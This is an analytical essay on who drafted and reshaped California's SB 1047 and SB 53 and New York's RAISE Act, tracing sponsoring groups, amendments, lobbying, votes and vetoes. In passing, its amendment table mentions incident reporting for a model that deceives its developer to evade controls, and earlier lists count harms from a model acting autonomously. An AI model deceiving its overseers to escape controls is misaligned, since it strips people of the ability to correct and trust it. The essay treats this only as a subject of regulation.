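The claim that Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, had drafted SB 1047 became common during the summer of 2024. On 15 July, Fortune still called him only a "proponent". Within days, Gorrell wrote that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name", apparently the first published version of the claim. Gorrell was mainly interested in whether Hendrycks stood to profit through Gray Swan, an AI safety company he had co-founded. Ball used the same phrase in August, but he was writing for the same magazine as Gorrell and referred readers to its earlier report for the full story, so his essay does not independently confirm the claim.

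An Ars Technica article of 29 July, reposted as Creative Collaboration's *From sci-fi to state law* (2024), makes the most explicit claim that Hendrycks himself drafted the bill. It calls him the "original drafter" and suggests that his fears explain the bill's language about AI acting on its own. The article gives no evidence for the label. It quotes Daniel Jeffries, a critic of the bill, as saying that nonprofits such as Hendrycks's originally drafted it, but Jeffries was talking about organisations and did not explain how he knew.

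Most of Gorrell's other evidence concerns campaigning. Soon after the bill was introduced, Hendrycks posted a detailed thread defending its provisions and linked to an Action Fund page that urged people to contact their legislators. On 2 July he testified for the bill in committee. A well-briefed supporter could have done all of this without ever seeing a draft.

Calvin's own words are better evidence. He said on the podcast that the groups had provided technical advice, but that Wiener and his staff "made the final call on all of the inclusions". Gorrell hinted that this might be a matter of semantics, and one person can indeed write a text that another merely approves. Ball had probably heard Calvin's remark, because the two were guests together on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, apparently the episode that Gorrell quotes. Ball's essay uses what Calvin said about the founding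 of the Action Fund but omits what he said about who made the final call.

Supporters have also been inconsistent about who wrote the bill. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that some legislators defer heavily to staff and outsiders, whereas Wiener was "very deeply in the details". But when Wiener defended the bill's scientific basis after the veto, he said that it "was crafted by some of the leading AI minds on the planet" (*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office). Each side seems to have emphasized or played down the experts' role to suit its argument at the time.

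The Action Fund and the other two groups almost certainly helped draft the bill, since Calvin, who worked on it, says they did. Hendrycks probably contributed, because he was the most senior technical person in any of the three groups. The only evidence that he wrote the original draft is an unsourced phrase in one news article.

### Where the provisions came from

Parts of the bill's first text had well-known precedents. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of very large models on the models' training, the ownership and protection of their weights, and the results of safety tests. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in April 2024 that SB 1047 used the same threshold as the order, 10^26 operations. Wiener defended the figure by saying that the largest models so far had used only about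 10^25. Testers had found warning signs but no dangerous capabilities in those models, so he thought it prudent to start testing at the next size up. According to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Wiener has said that the bill draws heavily on the order.

The list of harms came largely from the same place. In the version that the committee considered, a model had a "hazardous capability" if it could make any of these significantly easier to cause:

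- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats of comparable severity

Calvin traced the first three to the executive order, which also lists weapons of mass destruction, severe cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control. The $500 million figure is not in the order, and it is unclear who chose it. The Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety nonprofit that supported the bill, evidently did not, because it called the figure "remarkably high" and asked Wiener to remove it, which he did not do.

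The bill's safety duties resemble promises that AI companies had already made. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI told the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, protect unreleased model weights, and make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The committee's staff concluded that the firms facing regulation had "committed to implementing similar safeguards". Calvin described the whole bill as a way of writing such commitments into law, and also mentioned those that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul commitments came too late to be a source for the bill's first text, though they may have helped its supporters.

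Neither the executive order nor the White House commitments contained the provisions that caused the most trouble: a certificate that a developer had to sign under penalty of perjury, a duty to be able to shut down every copy of a model, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and a new state regulator. Somebody in the circle around Wiener added these between September 2023 and the spring of 2024, and Calvin's description of the groups' work suggests that they helped. No public document shows who proposed which provision.

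People who worked for the bill credit the idea for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, to Economic Security California Action, and it matches that group's concern with concentrated corporate power. The group may also have contributed a rule that Senator Scott Wiener's office announced alongside CalCompute, requiring cloud companies and frontier developers to publish their prices and not to discriminate between customers, but this is a guess based on the group's interests. If it is right, one of the bill's three sponsoring groups contributed mostly provisions unrelated to catastrophe.

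The origin of the whistleblower rules is unknown; neither the committee's staff nor Calvin explained it. Under the April version, developers could not prevent employees from reporting violations to the Attorney General or retaliate against those who did.

Legislative staff also wrote some of the text. The Senate committee's consultants worked with Wiener and stakeholders to produce a new definition of artificial intelligence. They started from the wording of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and added a phrase from the American standards agency NIST. They also told Wiener that several of his terms were too vague. For instance, the bill relied on "benchmarks commonly used" to compare models without specifying who would choose them. The consultants suggested more oversight too, perhaps through mandatory outside audits. The Future of Life Institute had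 also asked for independent audits, and the bill required them by mid-July, when Gorrell wrote about it.

### The amendments of June and August

On 20 May, when the bill was about to leave the Senate, Wiener wrote an open letter to the AI community. He invited amendments, said more than three months remained to make them, and promised a town hall meeting.

The most important change in June concerned which models the bill covered. The earlier text applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computing power in 2024. Because training becomes more efficient every year, the second test covered newer models that might match a 2024 model with far less computing power. But it also meant that the law would gradually cover smaller companies. Calvin said complaints about startups led Wiener to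 add a minimum training cost of $100 million, so a model had to exceed both the computing threshold and the cost. He argued that a startup that could spend $100 million on training could afford safety tests.

Developers of open models wanted protection from the shutdown duty because they cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Amendments limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. Staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", because the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch. Developers still had to guard against misuse of modified models. Calvin accepted that this would be harder for open developers and said critics had good-faith objections in this area.

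In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball wrote that his main criticisms had hardly changed since he read the first version. His first complaint was that the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state regulator, would be "inexpertly staffed" and exposed to political pressure.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, shared some of that concern and had far more influence on the outcome. The law would have applied to Anthropic, which wrote to the legislature offering to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Many people read this as opposition, but Calvin said the company had formally been neutral and deserved credit for engaging in detail. Anthropic doubted that California could run a new regulator well. It also objected to letting the Attorney General sue a developer for negligence when no disaster had occurred, according to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*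 (Brice, 2024).

Wiener's amendments of 15 August met a good part of these demands. The sponsoring groups published their own summary, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment that took neither side, described the bill as it stood after passage. Together with Brice's report, these show the following changes:

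| Subject | Earlier text | After the August amendments | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | None; the Attorney General enforces the law | Anthropic, among others |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | A civil penalty | Andreessen Horowitz, among others |
| Enforcement before any harm | The Attorney General could sue over a developer's negligence | Civil penalties only in limited circumstances, such as actual harm | Anthropic |
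| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Not recorded |
| Safety plans and audit reports | Sent to the regulator | Published with redactions; full text to the Attorney General on request | A result of removing the regulator |
| Prices for models and computing | A uniform public schedule | No requirement | Startups and larger companies |

Cost was another reason to drop the regulator. Calvin said California had a very large budget deficit and the changes saved money as the bill went through the appropriations committee. The amended bill kept some of the regulator's work by setting up a nine-member board and letting the state's Government Operations Agency update the computing threshold. AEI, a free-market think tank whose analyst criticised the bill, warned that the agency could apply its duties to any model that had cost $100 million. Supporters saw this arrangement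 as a safeguard, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* stressed that only a new law could extend the duties to developers spending less than $100 million.

Changing "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" brought the bill closer to existing law, because courts already use reasonable care to decide whether someone has been negligent. Mowshowitz explained that under the new wording nobody would have to prove a model safe or prevent every harm. Calvin thought that AI companies already owed the public this duty and that the bill mostly restated it.

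By then the pre-training safety certificate, much disputed in the spring, was also gone. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had called it a catch-22 because developers had to know what a model could do before training it, but could only find out by training it. The Senate committee's staff replied that the coalition had misread the text, since a developer that could not rule out the danger could still train the model with precautions. The final version required every developer it covered to take precautions.

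The sponsoring groups gave up the new regulator, criminal penalties, most of the power to punish carelessness before it caused harm, and coverage of cheaper models that matched the largest ones of 2024. They kept the shutdown duty, written safety plans, annual outside audits, liability for critical harms, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. Calvin thought the bill had improved, and granted that Anthropic's doubts about a new agency included "some fair points". He also noted that the bill had never contained several measures many people in AI safety wanted, such as licensing, strict liability or government testing of models. According to Kohler, some advocates considered the result watered down.

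This bargaining is hard to reconcile with the claim that the groups determined the text. In August, a company that the bill would have regulated got more changes than any of the groups did. But the groups' critics could reply that the amendments trimmed a framework the groups had helped to create. AEI's analyst pointed out that the core requirements for covered models had not changed substantially. The groups probably had the most influence over the early draft, and an early draft limits what people argue about later.

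### The final campaign and the votes

Anthropic wrote to Newsom later in August that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement and heavy reporting requirements. Kohler reports that the company based its case for legislation partly on its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts, which suggested that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. OpenAI opposed the amended bill, arguing in a letter of 21 August that Congress should regulate AI and that companies would leave California if the bill passed. Wiener called the second point a "tired argument", because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based.

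By mid-August, the sponsoring groups had gathered allies including the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and the AI startups Imbue and Notion. Elon Musk, whose company xAI Hendrycks advised, also endorsed the bill. According to Ball, Encode recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. He said after the veto that some of them supported the bill even though they dismissed the possibility of catastrophe, and he thought they simply disliked AI. Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* mentions another open letter to Newsom, from more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

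The actors and the AI company employees wrote to Newsom after the bill's text was finished, so their letters are evidence of campaigning, not drafting. The letters do make the bill's supporters look less like a single movement. The actors in particular had their own reasons for wanting limits on AI.

The Senate first passed SB 1047 in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 49 to 15 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Wiener's office). At least one Republican, Devon Mathis of Visalia, spoke for it before the vote, saying, "You have to put guardrails" (*AI safety bill passes California Legislature*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). The Senate then approved the Assembly's changes by 29 to 9 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, also from Wiener's office).

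Published counts of the Assembly vote differ slightly, and Aaronson gives 48 to 16. The differences may come from members changing their votes after the roll call. The Assembly's journal records such a change on another bill that spring, when a member switched from "aye" to "not voting" with the consent of the house.

The bill became weaker between May and August, yet the number of senators voting against it rose from one to nine. Calvin had noticed the same pattern outside the legislature, where opposition seemed to grow louder with each round of concessions. He suspected that many opponents cared less about the details than about stopping the first law of its kind. Another explanation is that few people had paid attention before May.

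### The veto and the replies

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message, he acknowledged "real threats posed by the technology". His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". According to the text quoted in Wikipedia's article on the Act, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also worried that the bill might hinder useful innovation.

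The industry coalition had made nearly the same objection in April, when it complained that the bill equated a model's size with its risk. Calvin had partly conceded the point in August, telling 80,000 Hours that some dangerous models would certainly fall outside the bill. But he argued that if someone can build a dangerous model for $10,000, it will spread regardless of California's liability law, so the law should target projects large enough for a state to influence.

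A concession to the bill's critics had widened the gap in coverage that Newsom objected to. The original text would have covered cheaper models once they performed as well as the largest models of 2024, but Wiener dropped that provision in June to reassure startups. Restoring it would not have fully met Newsom's objection, because a small model built for one dangerous purpose might do poorly on general benchmarks.

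Wiener replied that the message contradicted itself: the bill supposedly went too far and not far enough, and the risks were urgent but the state should be cautious. He said he would have welcomed this advice from the governor's office while there was still time to amend the bill. But he was glad that Newsom accepted the risks as real and saw a role for California.

Wiener's office published the sponsoring groups' statements on the veto with his own. Calvin called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" and said that catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Olle, of Economic Security California Action, blamed the power of a wealthy industry that wanted to avoid regulation. Gandhi, of Encode, warned of attacks on the financial system and the power grid. None of the three addressed the point about smaller models. In a joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB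 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the groups promised to keep working on AI safety legislation.

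## Who wrote SB 53

In early 2025, Wiener proposed a much smaller bill that kept only the two least disputed parts of SB 1047, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and the public computing cluster CalCompute. He said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* that October (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) that the plan was to consider adding more once the experts Newsom had appointed after the veto published their report.

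Encode and Economic Security California Action returned as sponsors, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, includes long lists of supporters and opponents, but the Action Fund is on neither. Wiener's and the three sponsors' announcements about SB 53 do not explain its absence. Some of the Action Fund's experience carried over with Calvin, who had moved to Encode.

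The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes the sponsoring groups' argument that the whistleblower rules were needed to fill a gap in existing law. California law protects employees who report that their employer is breaking a law, but hardly any laws governed AI development, so an engineer who reported a legal but dangerous practice would have no protection. The groups added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal channels for such reports.

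Nobody wrote to the committee to oppose SB 53 before its April hearing, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on 28 May. The version the senators passed covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, although later documents list the same vote with a much longer version of the bill.

### The working group's report as a source

Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. According to Wiener, two of them had opposed SB 1047 and the third was more sympathetic. They published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June, and endorsed no particular bill.

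Three weeks later Wiener expanded SB 53 to include duties for developers. Encode AI (2025) announced the change on 9 July and credited the working group's recommendations. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) that Wiener called the text "a working draft" and ended one social media post about it with "No liability."

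The table sets the main recommendations, as legislative staff and the sponsoring groups quoted them, beside the bill.

| Working group's advice | SB 53 in July | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers disclose risks and how they reduce them | Publish a safety protocol "in specific detail" | Publish a safety framework in more general terms |
| Disclose tests done before release, including outsiders' tests | Publish the results with each new model | Publish summaries |
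| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Yes, to the Attorney General | Yes, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Yes, including contractors | Yes, but only certain employees |
| Keep thresholds easy to update | The Attorney General may redefine who is covered | The Department of Technology advises the legislature |
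| Encourage independent evaluation | Annual audits from 2030, added in committee | No audits; developers describe how they use outside evaluators |
| Avoid thresholds based on company size | Revenue above $100 million, added in committee | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |

Most of the new duties therefore had a published source outside the sponsoring groups, and one of its lead authors was among the best-known critics of the groups' previous bill. This is the best evidence that the groups did not simply dictate SB 53.

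In some places, though, the report had less influence than the match suggests. The whistleblower rules were in the bill months before the final report, so the working group was agreeing with an existing provision. The bill's spring text also listed the catastrophes that would count, under the name "critical risk". The threshold of 10^26 operations, CalCompute, and the idea of publishing safety plans with redactions all came from SB 1047, and the working group may have taken some of its own ideas from the debate over that bill. Committee staff named SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act as inspirations alongside the report.

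The recommendations were also general. They called for transparency about risk but did not specify how many deaths make a catastrophe or how many days a company has to report an incident. Someone had to choose those numbers, but the drafts, like those of SB 1047, are not public. A supporting letter from the Secure AI Project and its allies traces the bill's provisions to passages in the report, in one case down to the numbered paragraph. The group evidently knew the drafting well and probably took part in it, but the letter was meant to win votes, and citing the report was its best argument.

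### What the committee added

The Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added to the bill in July, when its staff proposed amendments that Wiener accepted. The most important required an annual independent audit of whether a developer had kept to its own safety protocol. The staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They set the start date at 2030 because few firms could yet do such audits, and argued that the requirement would help create a market for them.

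The committee also required developers to state the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, and to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of any incident that put lives at imminent risk. Developers had to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but they didn't have to have that ability, which SB 1047 would have required. Penalties rose in steps from $10,000 for a harmless, unknowing violation to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created serious danger.

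The $100 million revenue threshold, meant to spare startups, came from a proposal made shortly before by Anthropic, a company the law would regulate. Committee staff supplied the bill's toughest enforcement provision.

### The September concessions

The audit requirement lasted less than two months. Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September, and a second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes as responses to opponents' concerns. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations had written to ask for many changes to the expanded bill. Comparing their letter with the September text shows which of the amendments they had requested.

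| Subject | July, with the committee's amendments | September | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Not recorded |
| Stolen or altered model weights | Report every case | Report only if someone is hurt or killed | Trade associations wanted narrower incident rules |
| A model that deceives its developer to evade controls | Report every case outside tests designed to provoke it | Report only if it materially raises catastrophic risk | Trade associations, as above |
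| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees responsible for safety risks | Trade associations, in part |
| Risks from a company's internal use of its models | Publish the assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state | Not recorded |
| City and county rules on frontier models | No provision | State law overrides them | Not recorded |
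| Independent audits | Annual from 2030 | None | Not recorded |
| Power to redefine who is covered | Attorney General | Legislature | Trade associations |
| False statements about risk | Forbidden | Forbidden unless reasonable and made in good faith | Trade associations, who wanted a looser rule |

Preemption is when a higher level of government displaces the laws of a lower one. SB 53 preempts local rules, so San Francisco, for instance, cannot add its own frontier AI rules.

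The trade associations got much, but not all, of what they wanted. They had asked for six exclusions from the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. Wiener accepted three: publicly available information, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. He kept cyberattacks, extortion and theft by deception in the definition. The associations also asked that companies be allowed to use their existing model cards, the documents that describe a model at its release, instead of a new kind of report, and the September text allows this.

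Wiener gave up more on contractors than the letter had requested. The associations objected to calling contractors "employees", because this might confuse other areas of employment law, and suggested the term "covered person" for both employees and contractors. The September text dropped contractors altogether. Staff pointed out that the bill would not protect outside auditors or people hired to test models for dangerous behaviour.

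The lower maximum penalty also came with drawbacks for industry. The bill lost its graded penalty scale and a 30-day grace period for harmless first violations, which the associations had wanted to be 60 days. They now complained that a paperwork error might cost $1 million, although the bill ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

Separately, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on 11 August, asking him to treat developers as complying with state law if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, Transformer reported. The final bill lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules in place of its own reporting requirements if they are at least as strict, but it makes no such allowance for the European code. OpenAI thus got part of what it wanted, though not necessarily because of the letter.

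Transformer also heard that companies were making most of their complaints in Wiener's office rather than in public, which may explain some of the gaps in the table. The choice of agency was also contested. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that outside interests have strong opinions about which agency should run a new law, while the agencies themselves often don't want the job.

The most important change was the loss of the audits. The working group had argued that developers alone could not fully understand the risks of their models, and SB 1047's sponsoring groups had kept audits in that bill through all its amendments. Neither the sponsoring groups nor the governor's experts controlled the final text of SB 53. Transformer wrote that enforcement would now depend on whistleblowers and incident reports, so catching a company that broke its own safety promises would nearly always require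 an insider to speak up.

### Votes, supporters and opponents

The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), compared with 49 to 15 for SB 1047. The Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes. When Newsom signed the bill, he presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

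In April, 13 organisations besides the sponsoring groups supported the bill, and many of them worked on AI safety. By September there were about 45. The AI-safety organisations, among them Redwood Research and the Existential Risk Observatory, still supported it, and so did the state's labour federation, a district council of ironworkers, the University of California and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. Hinton and Bengio also endorsed the expanded bill.

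Anthropic supported SB 53 outright, after sending a carefully qualified letter on SB 1047. It told the Assembly committee that disclosure was better than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and that competition might otherwise tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. The law would hold Anthropic's rivals to practices the company said it already followed, which is a respectable argument for the bill but also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to want it.

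The Chamber of Commerce and its allies remained opposed unless Wiener amended the bill further. Two other industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it outright. The Chamber of Progress complained of "hypothetical risks", much as opponents had in 2024. It also criticized the spring version's threshold, based on $100 million of computing costs, which Wiener had already replaced.

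### From liability to disclosure

SB 1047 would have restricted what developers could release and made them answerable for disasters, whereas SB 53 mainly requires large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as passed |
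|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety plan, security and the ability to shut the model down | No separate duty |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with published risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Annual | None |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Data centres | Must check whether customers plan to train a covered model | No duty |
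| Safety plans | Published with redactions | Published with redactions |
| Whistleblowers and CalCompute | Included | Included |

Under SB 1047, the first penalty for a model that used $100 million of computing could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum in SB 53.

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that SB 53 neither defines an adequate risk assessment nor stops a company from releasing a model that fails one. Wiener acknowledged that the law requires companies to be open about their policies without dictating them, and said that a company that had decided to ignore safety would have to say so and face the embarrassment. The law is somewhat stricter than he described, since a developer with over $500 million in revenue must have a framework and can be fined for breaking it. But because the company sets its own standards, it can write promises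 that are easy to keep.

Transformer noted that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care in later lawsuits. SB 53 itself creates no grounds for such lawsuits, but the disclosures it requires might be used as evidence in suits brought under existing law.

### Learning from the veto

One explanation for the change is that Wiener and the sponsoring groups learned what the governor would sign. They began with the uncontroversial parts, waited for the governor's own experts to report, and then built on that report. Wiener said he dropped liability because it "didn't fly". He disputed that SB 1047 had failed for lack of consultation. He said he had texted its 2023 outline to venture capitalists and others, and later sent a full draft to people who became opponents, some of whom thought it looked reasonable.

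Critics have a less flattering explanation, that the first bill tried to do too much. Ball argued this the day after the veto in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. His example was the rule about data centres checking their customers, a major policy that got little public debate because the bill contained so much else. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces and named audits, whistleblower protection and transparency as candidates. SB 53 contained all three for part of the summer. A year later, *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, called SB 53 a better first step than its "heavy-handed" predecessor.

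The two explanations overlap, since backers have reason to shrink a bill that overreaches politically. The critics need to show that the abandoned duties were bad policy, and the working group's report gives them only weak support. The group left liability aside, so its report neither endorsed nor refuted that part of SB 1047. Stanford Law School judged that legislators removed the limits on release for political reasons, not technical ones, and Wiener's own account fits this. Neither he nor the groups said they had come to think liability was a mistake.

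SB 53 did not close the gap in coverage that Newsom had put first in his veto message. It kept the vetoed bill's computing threshold and reserved its main duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, so a small developer with a dangerous model could escape even more of the law. The Chamber of Commerce quoted the veto message to Wiener in July, and in September it cited the working group's warning about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built an influential model with a small organisation. Newsom signed the bill anyway, probably because its much lighter obligations and the backing of his own experts mattered more to him than the gap in coverage.

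Ball's view of the two bills is consistent with this. In April 2024, in an email published as Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he called parts of SB 1047 "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". After the veto, but before SB 53 existed, he said on a Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was a good idea for the industry. Such transparency was most of what remained in SB 53, and he gave that bill his qualified approval in September 2025, after he had left a post as a White House adviser on AI. He put the chance that Newsom would sign the bill that month at about 75%.

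## Who wrote the RAISE Act and the bills that followed

Assemblymember Alex Bores says he wrote the first draft of New York's RAISE Act himself. Few state legislators have the technical background to make that claim plausible for a bill on frontier models. Bores has a master's degree in computer science, with a specialisation in machine learning, and worked in technology for nearly a decade before he ran for office in 2022. In a May 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, he described almost five years at Palantir, a data-analysis company, where he started as a data scientist and later led much of its government business. He then joined a startup that worked with early versions of the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The startup failed, he said in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*.

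Bores's voters had not asked for the bill. He guessed that AI would not rank near the top of a poll in his Manhattan district, although people he met often told him it frightened them. He focused on severe risks because most of his colleagues were working on existing harms and few people were thinking about what might come next. He also believed that AI companies had broken the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House by skimping on safety checks and releasing models without public safety documents, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

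### Drafts and edits

Bores sent his first draft to all the major AI developers in August 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the California legislature. He got back comments and marked-up edits. He sent a second draft in December and got another round. He published the bill in March 2025, took more edits, and amended it in May and again in June.

Bores told Transformer that some companies engaged in detail, but that venture capital groups in California chose not to send edits and later spent heavily to kill the bill. He did not say which companies sent edits or what they asked for, so it is impossible to match particular wording to particular firms. By the time he spoke to Tech Brew, he was running for Congress, partly on his AI record, and had good reason to present the bill as both his own work and the product of wide consultation.

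Some independent evidence comes from an MIT Technology Review reporter who saw the bill before Bores published it. The resulting article, reprinted in Government Technology as *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, shows that Bores started from SB 1047 and removed the parts that had caused trouble. He dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, the public computing cluster and the new government board. He kept written safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protections. Bores told the reporter that some of the criticism of SB 1047 had been in good faith and that he had made many changes in response.

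The groups that sponsored SB 1047 therefore influenced the New York bill, whether or not they sent Bores any text, because he built on a bill they had helped to write. He kept its term "critical harm" and, as MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) points out, its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. But he sided with SB 1047's critics on several of the points they had fought hardest over.

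A memo that Bores released with the bill listed four things AI companies should do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState added a fifth that the memo left out, a ban on releasing unsafe models. MultiState also quotes Bores as saying that the bill "just tries to reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all". That quote was very useful to opponents who wanted to show that fear of extinction lay behind a frontier bill, but it came from an elected legislator with a technical degree, not an advocacy group.

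### What went before the vote

The RAISE Act lost its audit requirement between March and June 2025. Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which required each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting as soon as the law took effect, and to publish the auditor's report with redactions. In May, Bores still listed third-party review among the bill's requirements. The version that passed in June, also titled *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did not require audits. It is unclear who asked for their removal. SB 53 lost its audit requirement in much the same way a few months later.

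The RAISE Act also lost its whistleblower protections. Bores said New York's labour law already covered most or all of the conduct in question, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The deleted section protected contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees, even when the dangerous practice they reported was legal.

Several smaller changes also favoured developers:

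- In March, a developer could be responsible for harm that someone else did with its model if it had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". By June, its activities had to be a substantial factor, and the other person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence that the developer could reasonably have prevented.
- A clause that let courts look past corporate structures designed to avoid liability disappeared.
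- So did a rule that would have made companies publish a safety plan before training their first frontier model.
- Fines of 5% of a developer's total spending on computing for its frontier models, rising to 15% for later violations, became fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

The fixed fines equal the percentage-based fines for a developer that has spent $200 million on computing. A company that had spent $1 billion would have faced a first fine of up to $50 million under the March text, so the change mainly helped the largest developers. It raised the maximum fine for developers that had spent between $100 million and $200 million.

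Two strict provisions survived. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The printed Senate bill listed 13 senators as sponsors, including two Republicans, Borrello and Palumbo.

### What the advocacy groups did in New York

Encode and the Secure AI Project publicly supported the RAISE Act. The notes to Firewall's podcast with Bores, *Tame the Beast Now*, link to safety bills in California, New York and Illinois that the two groups had endorsed. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, listed itself, Encode, Hinton and Bengio as supporters of the RAISE Act. Labour groups, startups and investors also backed the bill, according to Transformer.

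None of this is evidence of drafting. The best source on Encode's part is its founder, Revanur, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed in May 2026. She said Encode had helped pass the laws in both New York and California. In California, where Encode was a sponsoring group, she said it was "in the room" for many of the negotiations over SB 1047 and SB 53, and that organisations in other states don't usually get that access. By contrast, she credited the New York law to the leadership of Bores and Gounardes, and did not claim that Encode had written any of it.

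It is hard to tell from official documents who wrote these bills. The California Assembly listed SB 53's sponsoring groups in its committee analysis, but the printed New York bill names only senators. New York lobbying filings show who paid to influence a bill, but reporters have focused on those from opponents. Transformer used them to trace the lobbying contracts of an industry group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act.

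Public evidence shows that Encode and the Secure AI Project endorsed the RAISE Act and that Encode campaigned for it, but not that either group drafted it. They may have drafted it privately, but Bores needed less help than most legislators would have, and he is the only person on record as writing it. The claim that activists wrote these bills is weaker for the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed than for either California bill.

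### The governor's rewrite

Governor Hochul had until the end of 2025 to sign or veto the RAISE Act, and could bargain for a chapter amendment before signing. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its entire text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState. Bores negotiated a compromise that used much of SB 53's text but kept some of his own provisions.

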